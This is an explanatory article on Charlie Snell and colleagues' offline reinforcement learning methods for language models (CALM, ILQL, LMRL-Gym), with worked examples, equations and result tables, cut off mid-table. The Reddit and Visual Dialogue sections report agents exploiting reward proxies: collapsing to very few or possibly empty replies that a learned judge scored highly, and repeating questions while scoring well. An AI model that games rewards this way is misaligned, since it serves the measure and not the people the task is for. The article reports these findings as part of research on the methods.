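# Charlie Snell's research on offline reinforcement learning for language models

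## Training language models to reach goals from recorded data

Charlie Snell is a computer scientist who works on language models and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to choose actions that bring reward. He was an undergraduate and then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley. Snell names Dan Klein and Sergey Levine as his advisers on an older copy of his homepage. On a later version, he also says he has joined Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, to train coding agents.

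In 2022 and 2023 Snell, Levine and colleagues at Berkeley published three papers on how a language model might learn to reach a goal from recorded text. In April 2022 Snell, Yang and colleagues introduced CALM, a method for training dialogue agents, in *Context-Aware Language Modeling for Goal-Oriented Dialogue Systems*. In June 2022, before Snell started his doctorate, he, Kostrikov and colleagues introduced ILQL, a more general method, in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*. *LMRL Gym*, by Abdulhai, White, Snell and five others, followed in November 2023 with a benchmark of eight tasks for comparing such methods.

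### Imitation and its limits

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the tokens so far. Training adjusts the model to make the text in its training data as probable as possible. After fine-tuning (further training of this kind) on conversations between customers and travel agents, the model produces the replies that a travel agent would probably have typed. The training objective doesn't measure whether customers got what they asked for, so if the recorded agents often booked the wrong flight, the model will often book the wrong flight too.

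A second problem, which Snell and colleagues observed in the CALM paper, is that the last few lines of a conversation often predict the next line much better than the task information does. A model can therefore predict travel agents' sentences quite well while ignoring the table of available flights. The choice of flight determines whether the booking succeeds, but it changes only a few tokens in a long exchange, so a wrong choice adds little to the training loss.

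Late in 2023, Abdulhai and colleagues wrote that even the best models at the time rarely asked clarifying questions or made moves that would help only several turns later. Developers already used reinforcement learning to train models on human preferences, but most of that work was single-turn, meaning it improved one response at a time against a measure of quality.

The direct remedy is online reinforcement learning, in which the model talks to customers, receives a reward when a booking succeeds, adjusts, and repeats. Milica Gašić and colleagues trained a spoken dialogue system on live conversations with people as early as 2011. The drawback is that the method needs new conversations throughout training.

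One way around this is to replace the customer with a simulator. Several groups had done so before 2022 by training a second model to play the human. But a simulator helps only as far as it behaves like a person, because an agent trained against a poor one learns what works on the simulator rather than on people. Abdulhai and colleagues judged that convincing simulators of human dialogue had been exceptionally hard to build until large language models arrived. They used language models as simulators, but warned that the simulated replies might differ drastically from human ones. They wanted to test learning algorithms and did not claim to measure how well a model talks to people.

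Another approach simplified the learning problem. Engineers wrote by hand a short list of abstract situations and moves ("ask for the destination", "offer a flight"), used reinforcement learning to choose among the moves, and left the wording to a separate component. Snell and colleagues objected that such a design may suit only one domain, and that it separates the choice of words from the goal they should serve. They wanted a single model to decide both what to say and how to word it.

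Offline reinforcement learning trains a language model on conversations people have already had. AirDialogue, the flight-booking dataset used for CALM, contains 402,038 of them. Each record pairs a dialogue with its circumstances and a reward for how it ended, and the model gets no new conversations during training. This removes most of the cost, but the model can never try a different reply and see how the customer would have reacted.

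### Text generation as a decision problem

Applying reinforcement learning requires defining what the agent sees, what it can do, and what rewards it receives. The three papers use a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts in steps without seeing everything that matters. In flight booking, the full state consists of the flight the customer has in mind, the table of available flights, and the conversation so far. The agent sees only the table and the conversation, so it has to ask the customer about the flight, and it may also have to guess at things like the customer's patience.

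The CALM paper treats a whole utterance as one action, whereas ILQL and LMRL-Gym treat each token as an action, so a reply of twenty tokens is twenty actions. When the reply ends, the other speaker adds tokens to the history, and the agent continues from there. The observation has to include the whole history because a single token gives almost no information about the state of the conversation.

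An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action. A language model's policy is its probabilities for the next token, so any language model already has one. Snell and colleagues pointed out that a model trained on both sides of a conversation between a customer and a travel agent also predicts what the customer will say, so it contains a model of the customer as well as a policy for the travel agent.

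Reward is usually sparse. In the CALM paper, it is 1 if the dialogue ends in the right booking and 0 if it does not, with no intermediate reward. When each token counts as a separate action, most tokens receive no reward, and reward comes, if at all, at the end of a turn. This makes it hard to work out which earlier choices deserve the credit. Abdulhai and colleagues give the example of a seller who closes a sale several turns after mentioning an attractive feature of the product, where the learner has to connect the sale to that remark.

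### Estimating what an action is worth

Value functions are the usual tool for tracing reward backwards. Write *s* for the situation, *a* for an action and *r* for the immediate reward. V(*s*) is the total future reward an agent can expect from situation *s* if it follows a given policy. Q(*s*, *a*) is the same expectation when the agent first takes action *a* and follows the policy afterwards. The difference between them is the advantage:

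A(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*)

A positive advantage means the action is expected to earn more reward than the policy would earn on average from that situation. Later rewards usually count for slightly less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1.

Values at neighbouring steps have to agree with each other, and this is what makes them learnable from records. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the value of the situation it leads to. An update that enforces this agreement is a Bellman backup, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. In the form that looks for the best behaviour, it reads:

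Q(*s*, *a*) ← *r* + γ · (the highest Q(*s*′, *a*′) over the next actions *a*′)

where *s*′ is the next situation. If chance or another speaker has a hand in what comes next, the update averages over the possible next situations. Repeated backups carry information about a reward at the end of a dialogue towards its beginning, one step at a time.

Value-based methods use these estimates to choose actions. Policy-gradient methods, such as the widely used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), instead adjust the policy directly to make rewarded outputs more likely.

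### A toy example

Suppose an agent has two opening moves. The safe move always earns 4 and ends the episode. The risky move earns nothing but leads to a second choice, between an action worth 10 and an action worth 0. In the recorded data, half the agents opened with the safe move and half with the risky one. Of those who made the risky move, 1 in 10 then took the action worth 10, and the rest took the action worth 0. Rewards are not discounted.

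A model fine-tuned on the whole record copies these proportions. It plays safe half the time, for a reward of 4, and averages 1 the other half, so its expected reward is 2.5.

One-step improvement does better by estimating the value of the recorded behaviour and improving on it once. The second choice has a value of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, so the risky move is worth 1 and the safe move is worth 4. The improved agent therefore plays safe and earns 4. It would also make the right second choice if it faced one, because the good action there has an advantage of 10 − 1 = 9. But it never reaches that choice, because it values the risky move by how other agents played afterwards, even though it would play better itself.

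A Bellman backup values the second choice at 10, the value of the best recorded action. The risky opening is then also worth 10, so the agent takes it. This is multi-step improvement because the better second choice changes the estimate for the first, and would change the estimates for any earlier moves.

The term "single-step" has different meanings in different papers. The ILQL paper uses "single-step RL" for one-step improvement, while Abdulhai and colleagues use "single-step" for tasks that end after one response.

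Filtered fine-tuning, which imitates only the highest-reward part of the record, can do as well as the Bellman backup in this example. One episode in twenty earned 10, and a model that copies only those episodes will earn 10 too. Filtering works here because somebody in the record played the whole episode well.

In a variation of this example, a third opening leads to the same second choice but carries a penalty of 7. Everyone who took the action worth 10 used this opening, for a total of 3, while those who used the risky opening, which has no penalty, chose badly and earned 0. The best episodes are now the safe ones, so filtering recovers only their total of 4. The Bellman backup still finds the path worth 10 by joining the risky opening from one set of episodes to the good second choice from another. This is called stitching, and it combines good parts of different episodes into behaviour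 better than any one of them. Abdulhai and colleagues describe it as learning from the good actions in failed episodes while avoiding the bad actions in successful ones.

Luck is one of two things that make this harder in practice than in the toy example. If all the agents at the second choice had taken the same action and 1 in 10 had been lucky, the correct value would be 1, and 10 would be a mistake. A Bellman backup handles this in principle, because it takes the best value over actions but averages over chance outcomes. Filtered fine-tuning doesn't average over chance, so it will copy a clumsy travel agent who happened to get an easy customer.

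The other difficulty is specific to text. Two openings in the toy example lead to exactly the same second choice, but two dialogues with different openings never reach the same state, because the state includes every token so far. Stitching between them depends on the neural network giving similar values to histories that are worded differently but amount to the same position. How well a network does this has to be tested.

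### Five criteria for a practical method

The ILQL paper's project page lists five properties that an ideal reinforcement learning method for language tasks should have:

1. It is easy to use.
2. It can optimise whatever reward the user specifies.
3. It is practical in interactive settings such as dialogue.
4. It can learn from existing data.
5. It is "temporally compositional", which in plainer words means that it can stitch.

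Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues said that most methods then in use met some of these criteria but none met them all. They considered supervised learning, which includes fine-tuning, easy to use and able to learn from existing data. But plain fine-tuning does not take reward into account, so it fails the second criterion and has no way to meet the fifth.

Filtered fine-tuning is nearly as simple and does use reward, but only to choose which episodes to keep. The CALM paper objects that the filter discards potentially informative data. An unsuccessful dialogue may well contain several good questions before the mistake that made it fail. The method also imitates whole episodes, so it cannot deliberately stitch together good parts of different ones.

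Online reinforcement learning has roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues credited reinforcement learning with meeting the second, third and fifth criteria, because it accepts any reward, suits interaction and can reason across time. They criticized the methods of the day for needing complex systems and expensive human interaction. An online learner that collects its own episodes also makes little use of conversations recorded before its training began.

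The second criterion has a drawback, because a method that can optimise any reward will also optimise a badly chosen one. Success is easy to define in flight booking, but Snell and colleagues conceded in the CALM paper that it may be hard to define in other tasks. They also conceded that their method did not guarantee truthful answers.

Offline reinforcement learning appealed to the Berkeley group because it could, in principle, meet all five criteria by combining the data and simplicity of supervised learning with the reward and stitching of reinforcement learning. Its ease of use was in doubt, because most offline methods need a value function, and the CALM paper notes that estimating one with a language model is not straightforward. The backup can also introduce errors. The toy example used only the best recorded action, but a neural network will produce a value for any token in its vocabulary,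 including tokens that no one ever used in that situation. Without new conversations to correct it, a single overestimate can spread backwards through every earlier step. CALM avoided the problem by doing without a value function. The paper acknowledges that this gave up the ability to recombine good parts of mediocre dialogues, and names value learning as a direction for future work.

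## How CALM and ILQL learn from recorded text

CALM and ILQL both start from a pretrained language model and a fixed set of recorded text, but they use rewards differently. CALM changes the tasks attached to recorded dialogues so that the dialogues become successful examples for the model to imitate. ILQL estimates how much future reward each token will bring and uses these estimates to make the model more likely to choose tokens with higher estimates.

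### The flight-booking task

Snell and colleagues tested CALM on AirDialogue, a dataset built by Wei, Le and colleagues (2018). A program generated a customer's 12 travel requirements and a table of 30 flights for the agent, and people then played the two roles in a chat window. Many requirements are loose (90% of customers accept any cabin class), but the dates and airports alone can rule out most of the table. About 80% of customers want to book a flight, and the rest want to change or cancel a reservation.

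A booking dialogue succeeds only if the agent ends it by booking a suitable flight or correctly reporting that there is none. The people who played agents had a search tool that returned the cheapest matching flights, but CALM's model has to find the flight in the table without one.

### CALM's training method

The main idea in CALM is to relabel recorded dialogues by replacing the flight table with one that makes the agent's choice correct. If an agent told a customer that no flight was suitable when one was, Snell and colleagues substitute a table in which no flight is suitable. If the agent booked the wrong flight, the new table gives that flight the properties the customer wanted. To find such a table, they draw random tables from the distribution that produced the dataset until the dialogue earns full reward with one of them. They also find new tables for successful dialogues, because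 a huge number of tables fit any one conversation. This gives the model many more examples of a table matched with the right choice.

The swap is valid only if the customer's words did not depend on the table. This is nearly true in AirDialogue, since customers never see the table. Replacing the customer's desired flight would not work, because customers talk about what they want. Snell and colleagues also give a bargaining example, in which an agent fails to get the item it wanted and settles for a lesser one. Relabelling the lesser item as valuable would make this look like skilled bargaining, when the result came mainly from what the other side was willing to give up.

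Relabelling has a small problem even in flight booking. If a customer rejected the agent's first suggestion and accepted the second, the relabelled dialogue still contains the bad suggestion, so the model may learn to offer wrong flights and rely on customers to reject them. Snell and colleagues found that such cases were rare.

Relabelling supplies good examples, but the model can still ignore the table. CALM therefore adds an auxiliary loss so that the choice of flight has a large effect on the training loss. At every token, a small classifier on top of the language model predicts which of the 30 flights, if any, the dialogue will recommend.

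Reading the table is hard in itself, so the model first trains on this task without any dialogue. Each example consists of a table, a list of requirements and the correct final action. The model suddenly began to learn the task after about 2 million examples and became proficient after roughly 2 million more.

CALM can also plan during a conversation. Because the language model predicts both speakers, it can simulate the rest of the dialogue. The planner samples 32 complete continuations, or rollouts, and estimates whether each ends in success. The agent then says the next line from the highest-scoring one. To score a rollout, a second model infers the customer's requirements from the dialogue, and a program checks the booking against them. These scores were right for 94% of validation dialogues, even though the second model identified the customer's price limit only 37% of the time, often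 because the customer had never mentioned it.

### CALM's results

Snell and colleagues compared CALM with two other systems. One was GPT-2 small, the 124-million-parameter language model that CALM is based on. They trained it only on successful dialogues, a form of filtered fine-tuning. *AirConcierge* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the other, the previous best system, which turns the conversation into a database query and retrieves the matching flights. With greedy decoding, the agent produces a single reply without simulating what follows.

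| Agent | Success, greedy decoding | Success, 32 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| CALM | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| AirConcierge | 0.81 | not tested |
| People | 0.88 (no decoding involved) | not applicable |

CALM's success rate was seven percentage points higher than AirConcierge's and fifty points higher than plain GPT-2's. GPT-2 imitated the recorded replies slightly better, scoring 35.75 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap, against CALM's 32.88. But when the right outcome was a booking, GPT-2 succeeded only 6% of the time, against 85% for CALM. Most of GPT-2's successes came from easier cases, such as cancelling a reservation or reporting that none existed.

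Tests that removed parts of CALM show that it depends heavily on reading the table. Success fell from 0.88 to 0.78 without the auxiliary loss, and to 0.66 without relabelling. Without table pretraining it fell to 0.39, almost the level of plain GPT-2. With both table pretraining and relabelling removed, it was 0.42, so relabelling helped only when the model could read the table.

All of these systems talked to a simulated customer, another GPT-2 small fine-tuned on successful dialogues, in the same 1,000 scenarios. Chen and colleagues reported that AirConcierge chose the right flight 72.2% of the time with their own simulator, but it reached 82% with the one built for CALM, a difference larger than CALM's lead. The comparison between systems is still fair because they all faced the same customer, but the comparison with people is weaker. The human figure probably comes from the AirDialogue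 recordings, in which Wei and colleagues found that 88.5% of dialogues ended correctly. The human agents in those recordings were talking to people and had the search tool. CALM therefore matched a human success rate under different conditions, and nobody measured its success with real customers.

Rollouts helped GPT-2 much more than they helped CALM. Snell and colleagues suspected that the simulated customer's mistakes limited success to around 90%. They also took the gain from planning as a sign that imitation had left room for improvement. CALM's relabelling and auxiliary loss need some design work for each new task, and the method cannot stitch together good parts of different recorded dialogues. ILQL added the missing value learning two months later.

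### Learning values without trying new actions

ILQL gets its value-learning method from implicit Q-learning (IQL), which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine developed for simulated robots (*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, 2021). IQL estimates the value of the best recorded actions without evaluating any others, whereas an ordinary Bellman backup also evaluates actions that never appear in the data.

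To do this it trains Q and V with different losses. For text, write *h* for the history of tokens so far, *a* for the recorded next token, *r* for its reward, and *h*′ for the history at the agent's next choice. The loss for Q is an ordinary squared error:

L_Q = average of (*r* + γ · V(*h*′) − Q(*h*, *a*))²

This is a Bellman backup with V(*h*′) in place of the highest next Q-value. For it to work, V must be close to the value of the best recorded action, so V has an asymmetric loss:

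L_V = average of *w* · (Q(*h*, *a*) − V(*h*))²

Here *w* is τ when Q(*h*, *a*) is above V(*h*), and 1 − τ when it is below. The V that minimises this loss is the τ-expectile of the Q-values. At τ = 0.5 the two weights are equal, so V is the ordinary average. At higher τ, Q-values above V get more weight than those below it, so V moves towards the Q-value of the best recorded action.

In the toy example, 10% of agents at the second choice took the action worth 10 and 90% took the one worth 0. The loss is smallest where the upward and downward pulls on V balance:

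τ · 0.1 · (10 − V) = (1 − τ) · 0.9 · V

At τ = 0.5 this gives V = 1, the value of the recorded behaviour. V rises to 5 at τ = 0.9 and about 9.2 at τ = 0.99, and approaches 10 as τ approaches 1. The Q-loss then passes this value back to the risky opening, which becomes worth more than the safe opening's 4 once τ exceeds about 0.86. At τ = 0.7 the risky opening is worth only about 2.1, so the agent would still choose the safe one. Raising τ therefore moves the method gradually from one-step to multi-step improvement.

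Kostrikov and colleagues note that a τ very close to 1 makes the optimisation harder, even though it would seem best. They used 0.7 for simulated walking and running, and 0.9 for mazes in which the agent had to join pieces of different recorded routes. On the six maze datasets, IQL scored 63 on average, compared with 21 for one-step improvement and 22 for imitating the best tenth of the data. On the walking and running tasks, where the recordings included many good episodes, all three scored between 74 and 77.

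These maze results are good evidence that the method can stitch, but stitching is harder in text because, unlike routes through a maze, dialogues with different openings never reach the same state. Most histories in the data also have only one recorded next token, so the network can estimate an expectile over several choices only by generalising from similar histories.

### Separating good choices from luck

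A simpler design would train only Q and apply the asymmetric loss directly to its backup, but that loss would not distinguish high results caused by good actions from those caused by luck. In the version of the toy example where everyone takes the same action and 1 in 10 is lucky, the action is worth 1, but the simpler design would give it a value of 5 with τ = 0.9.

IQL avoids the mistake by keeping the two averages separate. The symmetric Q-loss averages over outcomes, so Q is 1. The asymmetric V-loss compares only actions, and there is just one here, so V is also 1. In a dialogue, much of the luck comes from the other speaker. When an agent finishes a reply, the Q-value of its last token averages over the ways customers responded to similar replies, so a high τ doesn't raise that value to what it would be if every customer were easy to please.

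### Turning values into text

After learning its values, IQL trains a separate policy by imitating the recorded actions, with more weight on those that have a high advantage. ILQL skips this second policy and combines the values with an ordinary fine-tuned language model at the moment of generation. Its rule is:

π(*a* | *h*) ∝ π_β(*a* | *h*) · exp(β · (Q(*h*, *a*) − V(*h*)))

π_β is the fine-tuned model, which approximates the behaviour policy, and its subscript is only a label. The β in the exponent is a number that controls how strongly the values affect the text. The symbol ∝ means that the results are rescaled so the probabilities add up to 1.

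The rule follows from a trade-off between earning more reward and staying close to the recorded text. For each history, take the policy π that maximises

expected advantage under π − (1/β) · KL(π, π_β)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π departs from π_β. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to add up to 1, gives

log π(*a* | *h*) = log π_β(*a* | *h*) + β · (Q(*h*, *a*) − V(*h*)) + a constant

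and taking exponentials gives the sampling rule. In practice, ILQL adds β times the advantage to the language model's score for each token. IQL's weighted imitation aims at the same distribution, but with ILQL a user can change β without retraining anything.

In the toy example's second choice, τ = 0.9 gives V = 5, so the good action has an advantage of +5 and the bad one −5. With β = 0.5, the good action's weight is 0.1 · exp(2.5), or about 1.22, and the bad action's is 0.9 · exp(−2.5), or about 0.07. The good action's probability rises from 10% to about 94%.

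At the opening, the two moves are worth 5 and 4, so the preference is weaker, and the risky move rises only from 50% to 62%. The agent averages about 7.4 per episode, compared with 2.5 for plain fine-tuning. Setting β to 2 would raise the average to about 9.3. But a higher β also makes the text depend more on the value estimates and less on the language model that keeps it fluent, so errors in those estimates do more damage.

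V is the same for every token that could follow a given history, so it cancels when these probabilities are rescaled. It affects them only through training, where it determines the values that Q passes back to earlier choices.

### Correcting values for unseen tokens

The two losses train Q only on tokens that appear in the data, but the sampling rule uses a Q-value for every token in the vocabulary. Most of those tokens never follow the given history in the data, and nothing described so far stops the network from giving one of them a very high value. With β = 0.5, a Q-value that is too high by 20 multiplies a token's weight by about 22,000. A token with a one-in-a-million chance would then appear about 2% of the time. If errors of this size occurred at every step, a twenty-token reply would have about a one-in-three chance of containing at least one such token.

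An offline agent cannot discover such errors by trying the tokens, so Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added a penalty that lowers Q-values in general and raises those of recorded actions. In ILQL it takes the form:

L_C = average of (log Σ exp(Q(*h*, *a*′)) − Q(*h*, *a*))

The sum runs over every token *a*′ in the vocabulary. The loss is the cross-entropy loss used to train language models, with Q-values in place of the model's usual scores. It pushes each token's Q-value down more strongly the larger that token's share of the sum, so badly overestimated tokens are pushed down hardest. It also pushes the recorded token's Q-value up.

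In Kumar and colleagues' method, the penalty also protects the Bellman backup, because the backup uses actions the agent would choose. ILQL's backup uses only recorded tokens, so its penalty mainly protects the sampling step.

The penalty's drawback is that it favours common tokens over rare ones whether or not they earn reward. On its own, it would make Q copy the frequencies in the data. In the toy example, the bad action is nine times as common as the good one, so its Q-value would end up higher by the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. ILQL therefore gives the penalty an adjustable weight, which has to be large enough to control the Q-values of unseen tokens but small enough not to outweigh the reward.

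*On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (2023) describes a later variant that ties the Q-values to a language model's scores instead of the recorded tokens. This variant should penalise good but unrecorded wording less, because a language model gives probabilities for all the plausible next tokens, while a record usually gives only one for each history.

### Networks and cost

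ILQL uses three transformers (the type of neural network behind most language models) during training. The first is the fine-tuned language model, π_β. The second estimates values through small output layers called heads, two for Q and one for V. Each Q-head gives a number for every token in the vocabulary, while the V-head gives a single number for the history. ILQL uses the lower of the two Q-estimates to reduce the risk of overestimation. The third is a slowly updated copy of the second, which gives V a steadier target than Q-values that change at every training step.

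The heads are a weak point because they start with random weights, while the rest of the network is pretrained. *Q-SFT* (2024) avoids them by learning Q-values as token probabilities with a weighted form of the fine-tuning loss, so that learning builds on the language model's pretraining. ILQL's arrangement is still in use, though. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) includes a version of ILQL with two Q-heads and one V-head, each reduced to a single linear layer on the base language model.

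The extra networks roughly double the training time. Generation uses only two networks, the language model and the value network, and both have to process every token. This still takes much less computation than CALM's planning, which simulates 32 complete conversations before each reply, because ILQL looks ahead during training instead.

ILQL is harder to set up than fine-tuning, although the project page for *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* describes it as easy to use. A user has to choose τ, β and the penalty weight, and poor choices can leave the agent copying the recorded text or relying on wrong value estimates.

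## What the experiments found: word games, dialogue, Reddit comments and LMRL-Gym

ILQL's Bellman backups are worth using only where multi-step improvement earns more reward than simpler methods. *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* tests for such cases in a word game, a question-asking dialogue and Reddit comments, with models the size of GPT-2 small. The one-step method in these tests is ILQL with τ set to 0.5, so comparing it with multi-step ILQL isolates the effect of a higher τ.

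### Wordle

A Wordle player has six guesses to find a hidden five-letter word. Coloured feedback after each guess shows which letters are in the right place, which belong elsewhere, and which are absent. The agent receives −1 for every wrong guess, so a score of −2 means it found the word on its third try.

Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues first built a dataset meant to mislead one-step improvement. An expert who always picks the most informative word played 9% of the games. A mediocre player, who guesses at random half the time and otherwise picks a word that fits the clues, played 45.5%. A misleading player, who makes the expert's first two guesses and then repeats them, played the other 45.5%. So about five in six of the games that open like an expert's go badly, and averaging over recorded play undervalues that opening, as it undervalued the risky move in the toy example. ILQL's Q-function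 ranked the best actions higher more often than the one-step Q-function did. The backups evidently work as intended on sequences of tokens, though the researchers designed the data to produce this contrast and compared value estimates here, not games won.

The more natural test uses 214,930 games that people posted on Twitter. The posts show only the colours, so the researchers fitted words from a 200-word list to them. The fitted games keep the number of guesses people needed, but not the words they chose. ILQL scored −2.13 on this data, one-step improvement −2.23, filtered fine-tuning −2.38 and plain fine-tuning −2.61, with error margins of about 0.03. A scripted expert scored −1.75. One-step improvement achieved about four-fifths of ILQL's gain over plain fine-tuning, and all the later steps together saved a tenth of a guess.

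Even that tenth depends on tuning. The researchers tried twelve combinations of τ and β for ILQL and four values of β for the one-step method, and reported the best result for each. At τ = 0.9, every ILQL setting did worse than the best one-step setting. When either agent chose letters by its Q-values alone, without the language model, it lost every game. A likely cause is wrong Q-values for letters that never occurred in that position, because the penalty on unseen tokens had a weight of only 0.0001 in this task.

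### Visual Dialogue

In the second task, the agent gets a caption for a picture it cannot see and asks questions about the picture. A simulated partner trained by Abhishek Das and colleagues answers. After each answer, another model tries to identify the picture by ranking candidates based on the dialogue. The agent loses 1 point per turn until the true picture ranks above half of the pictures that were ahead of it at the start.

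A second version of this standard reward also subtracts 2 points whenever the partner answers exactly "yes" or "no", so the agent has to learn which of its questions lead to those answers. Because people often answer yes/no questions at greater length, a third, stricter version subtracts 2 points for any answer containing a word or phrase from a list that includes "maybe", "can't" and "looks".

| Method | Standard | Yes/no penalty | Strict penalty |
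|---|---|---|---|
| ILQL | −5.21 | −5.57 | −6.57 |
| One-step improvement | −5.14 | −5.91 | −7.63 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | −5.07 | −7.48 | −9.13 |
| Plain fine-tuning | −5.25 | −10.85 | −15.16 |

ILQL shows no clear advantage on the standard reward. The four methods' scores differ by less than 0.2, each with an error margin of about 0.13, and filtered fine-tuning scores highest. The people in the recordings already asked useful questions, which left little to improve. They also asked many yes/no questions, so the recordings become poor examples when either of the two penalties for such questions is added. ILQL then beats the one-step method by 0.34 under the milder penalty and by 1.06 under the strict one. Filtered fine-tuning scores much lower, probably because even the best tenth of the dialogues contain many yes/no questions. One-step improvement again accounts for about nine-tenths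 of ILQL's gain over plain fine-tuning.

Avoiding yes/no questions barely lowered the agent's score on the standard reward. The ILQL agent trained under the strict penalty scored −5.29, about as well as the agent trained on that reward, whereas the standard agent scored −14.97 under the strict penalty. But a good score did not guarantee a good conversation. In one published sample, the strict agent asks what colour some people's shirts are, then their trousers, then repeats both questions.

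Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues used the yes/no penalty to test which parts of ILQL matter. One variant replaced ILQL's backup with the standard one, which takes the highest Q-value over every token in the vocabulary, and kept the penalty on unseen tokens. It scored −7.32, worse than one-step improvement. Repeated backups therefore helped when V kept them close to the recorded actions, but were no advantage in themselves.

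Another pair of variants treated whole utterances as actions, sampling up to 16 possible questions and asking the one with the highest value. The multi-step version scored −5.89 and the one-step version −7.35, a wider gap than when each token was an action. CHAI, an earlier utterance-level method that Siddharth Verma, Levine and others had developed for bargaining, tied with ILQL at −5.57. But CHAI took 12 seconds per dialogue, compared with 5 for ILQL, and needed over 30 hours of preprocessing on a GPU. It was also harder to tune, because its scores varied more from one setting to another (a standard deviation of 1.11, compared with 0.46 for ILQL).

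The last comparison was between two ways of turning values into text. The first was to train a separate policy by weighted imitation, as the original IQL does (labeled AWR in the paper, for advantage-weighted regression). This gave −5.96 at best and fell to about −12, below plain fine-tuning, at the two higher values of β that the researchers tried. The second, adding the advantages to the language model's scores, avoided this drop.

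### Reddit comments and noisy rewards

In the third experiment, which is single-turn, the agent reads a Reddit post or comment and writes one reply, so value backups run only from the end of the reply to its earlier tokens. The training data contains 4 million comments. The toxicity reward is 0, −5 or −10, assigned by an OpenAI filter. The upvote reward is 10 if a comment's vote count is positive and 0 otherwise. Some agents learned from the real votes and others from the predictions of a model trained on votes, which was also used to evaluate both groups.

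| Method | Toxicity | Toxicity, noise added | Real upvotes | Predicted upvotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILQL | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.83 | 10.0 |
| One-step improvement | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.23 | 10.0 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | −0.74 | −1.61 | 7.06 | 7.86 |
| Plain fine-tuning | −3.51 | −3.48 | 4.87 | 4.87 |

Filtered fine-tuning used only comments labelled harmless, but the resulting model still wrote toxic ones. Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues attribute this to noise in the labels. Suppose a certain kind of sarcastic reply is borderline, and half of the examples receive a reward of −5 more or less by chance. The filter removes that half, and the model learns from the rest to write similar replies, half of which will also receive −5. A Q-function learns from both halves, so it gives such replies an average value of −2.5 and steers the model towards replies that reliably earn 0.

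To test this explanation, the researchers randomly relabelled each comment with the middle score as either harmless or highly toxic. Filtering's score fell from −0.74 to −1.61, while both value-based methods stayed at 0.0. This supports the argument about noise, and learning values from good and bad examples together is what protects an agent here. The result is not evidence for multi-step improvement, because the one-step method resisted the noise equally well.

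People broadly agreed with the automatic filter. In a preliminary study, 41 participants judged 43 of 159 comments to be toxic for plain fine-tuning, 12 of 158 for filtered fine-tuning, and 0 of 159 for the one-step method. For ILQL, they judged 0 of 164 to be toxic at β = 32 and 4 of 164 at β = 4.

ILQL's near-perfect scores came with much less varied replies, because a high β concentrates the agent's probability on very few of them. The paper measures this variety as entropy, where *H* nats corresponds to an even choice among e^*H* replies. Plain fine-tuning has an entropy of about 130 nats. ILQL's entropy was 2 nats when it scored 0.0 on toxicity, equivalent to about seven replies, and 0.18 nats when it scored 9.83 on real upvotes, equivalent to barely more than one. Raters judged a set of comments written at β = 4 more diverse than a set written at β = 32 in 282 of 289 comparisons.

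Lower values of β allow a fairer comparison. On toxicity, ILQL scores −0.12 with an entropy of 79 nats, against −0.74 for filtering at 81, so its advantage over filtering is real. The one-step method makes about the same trade-off as ILQL, scoring −0.34 at 111 nats and −0.07 at 38. At the highest β, its perfect score probably comes from empty replies, since its replies there scored exactly 0 on BERTScore, as empty ones would. BERTScore measures similarity to the human replies, and the other agents scored around 0.8 on it even when their replies shared hardly any words with the human ones.

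The upvote result is less convincing. ILQL scored 6.29 with 39 nats of entropy, below filtering's 7.06 at 101 nats, and it scored 7.47 with only 8 nats. Its large lead over one-step improvement is also hard to interpret. ILQL used τ = 0.6 here, close to the one-step method's 0.5, but raising β increased ILQL's score to 9.83 and reduced the one-step agent's to 0.09. Once an agent produces only a few different replies, its score may depend mostly on whether the judging model scores those particular replies highly. Human evaluation could not resolve this because people were unable to rate likely upvotes reliably. Many of the comments, whichever method wrote them, were short phrases such as "Yes" or "Thank you".

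### LMRL-Gym's tasks and scale

LMRL-Gym tests the same question on a wider range of tasks and adds online methods. Abdulhai and colleagues designed its eight tasks around abilities such as stitching, assigning credit and gathering information:

- **Maze:** reach a goal from any position. Each recorded path stays within one of three parts of the maze, so none leads all the way from a distant start to the goal.
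- **Text-Nav:** carry stale food to the fridge in a ten-room house. Each of the two recorded players is competent in only half of the rooms and moves at random in the others.
- **Wordle:** the game described above, with 400 words and a million games by a weak scripted player.
- **Chess:** full games against Stockfish, a chess program, at a fixed strength.
- **Endgames:** chess positions with few pieces, recorded with a mixture of optimal and random moves.
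- **Twenty Questions:** identify one of 158 objects with yes/no questions.
- **Guess My City:** identify one of 100 cities, with open-ended questions allowed.
- **Car Dealer:** sell a car to a buyer who wants discounts, wants features or is impatient.

GPT-3.5 wrote 1,000 conversations for the two guessing games. Smaller models fine-tuned on these then conversed with each other to produce a dataset of 100,000, and one of these models also acts as the agent's conversation partner during testing. Car Dealer uses a similar process. The agents are GPT-2 models, ranging from the small version for the text games to the 1.5-billion-parameter version for Car Dealer.

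The one-step method, Monte Carlo value learning, trains Q to predict the total reward that followed each action in the dataset, without Bellman backups. PPO learns online, and GPT-4 receives only a prompt with a few examples. On the scale below, 0 is the lowest possible return, 50 is the dataset average and 100 is the maximum. Maze and Text-Nav each have a second version that hides part of the agent's situation.

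| Task | Fine-tuning | Filtered | Monte Carlo | ILQL | PPO | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 58.2 | 68.9 | 75.0 | 99.9 | 79.7 | 78.2 |
| Maze, partly hidden | 53.1 | 50.1 | 52.4 | 76.3 | 42.4 | 60.4 |
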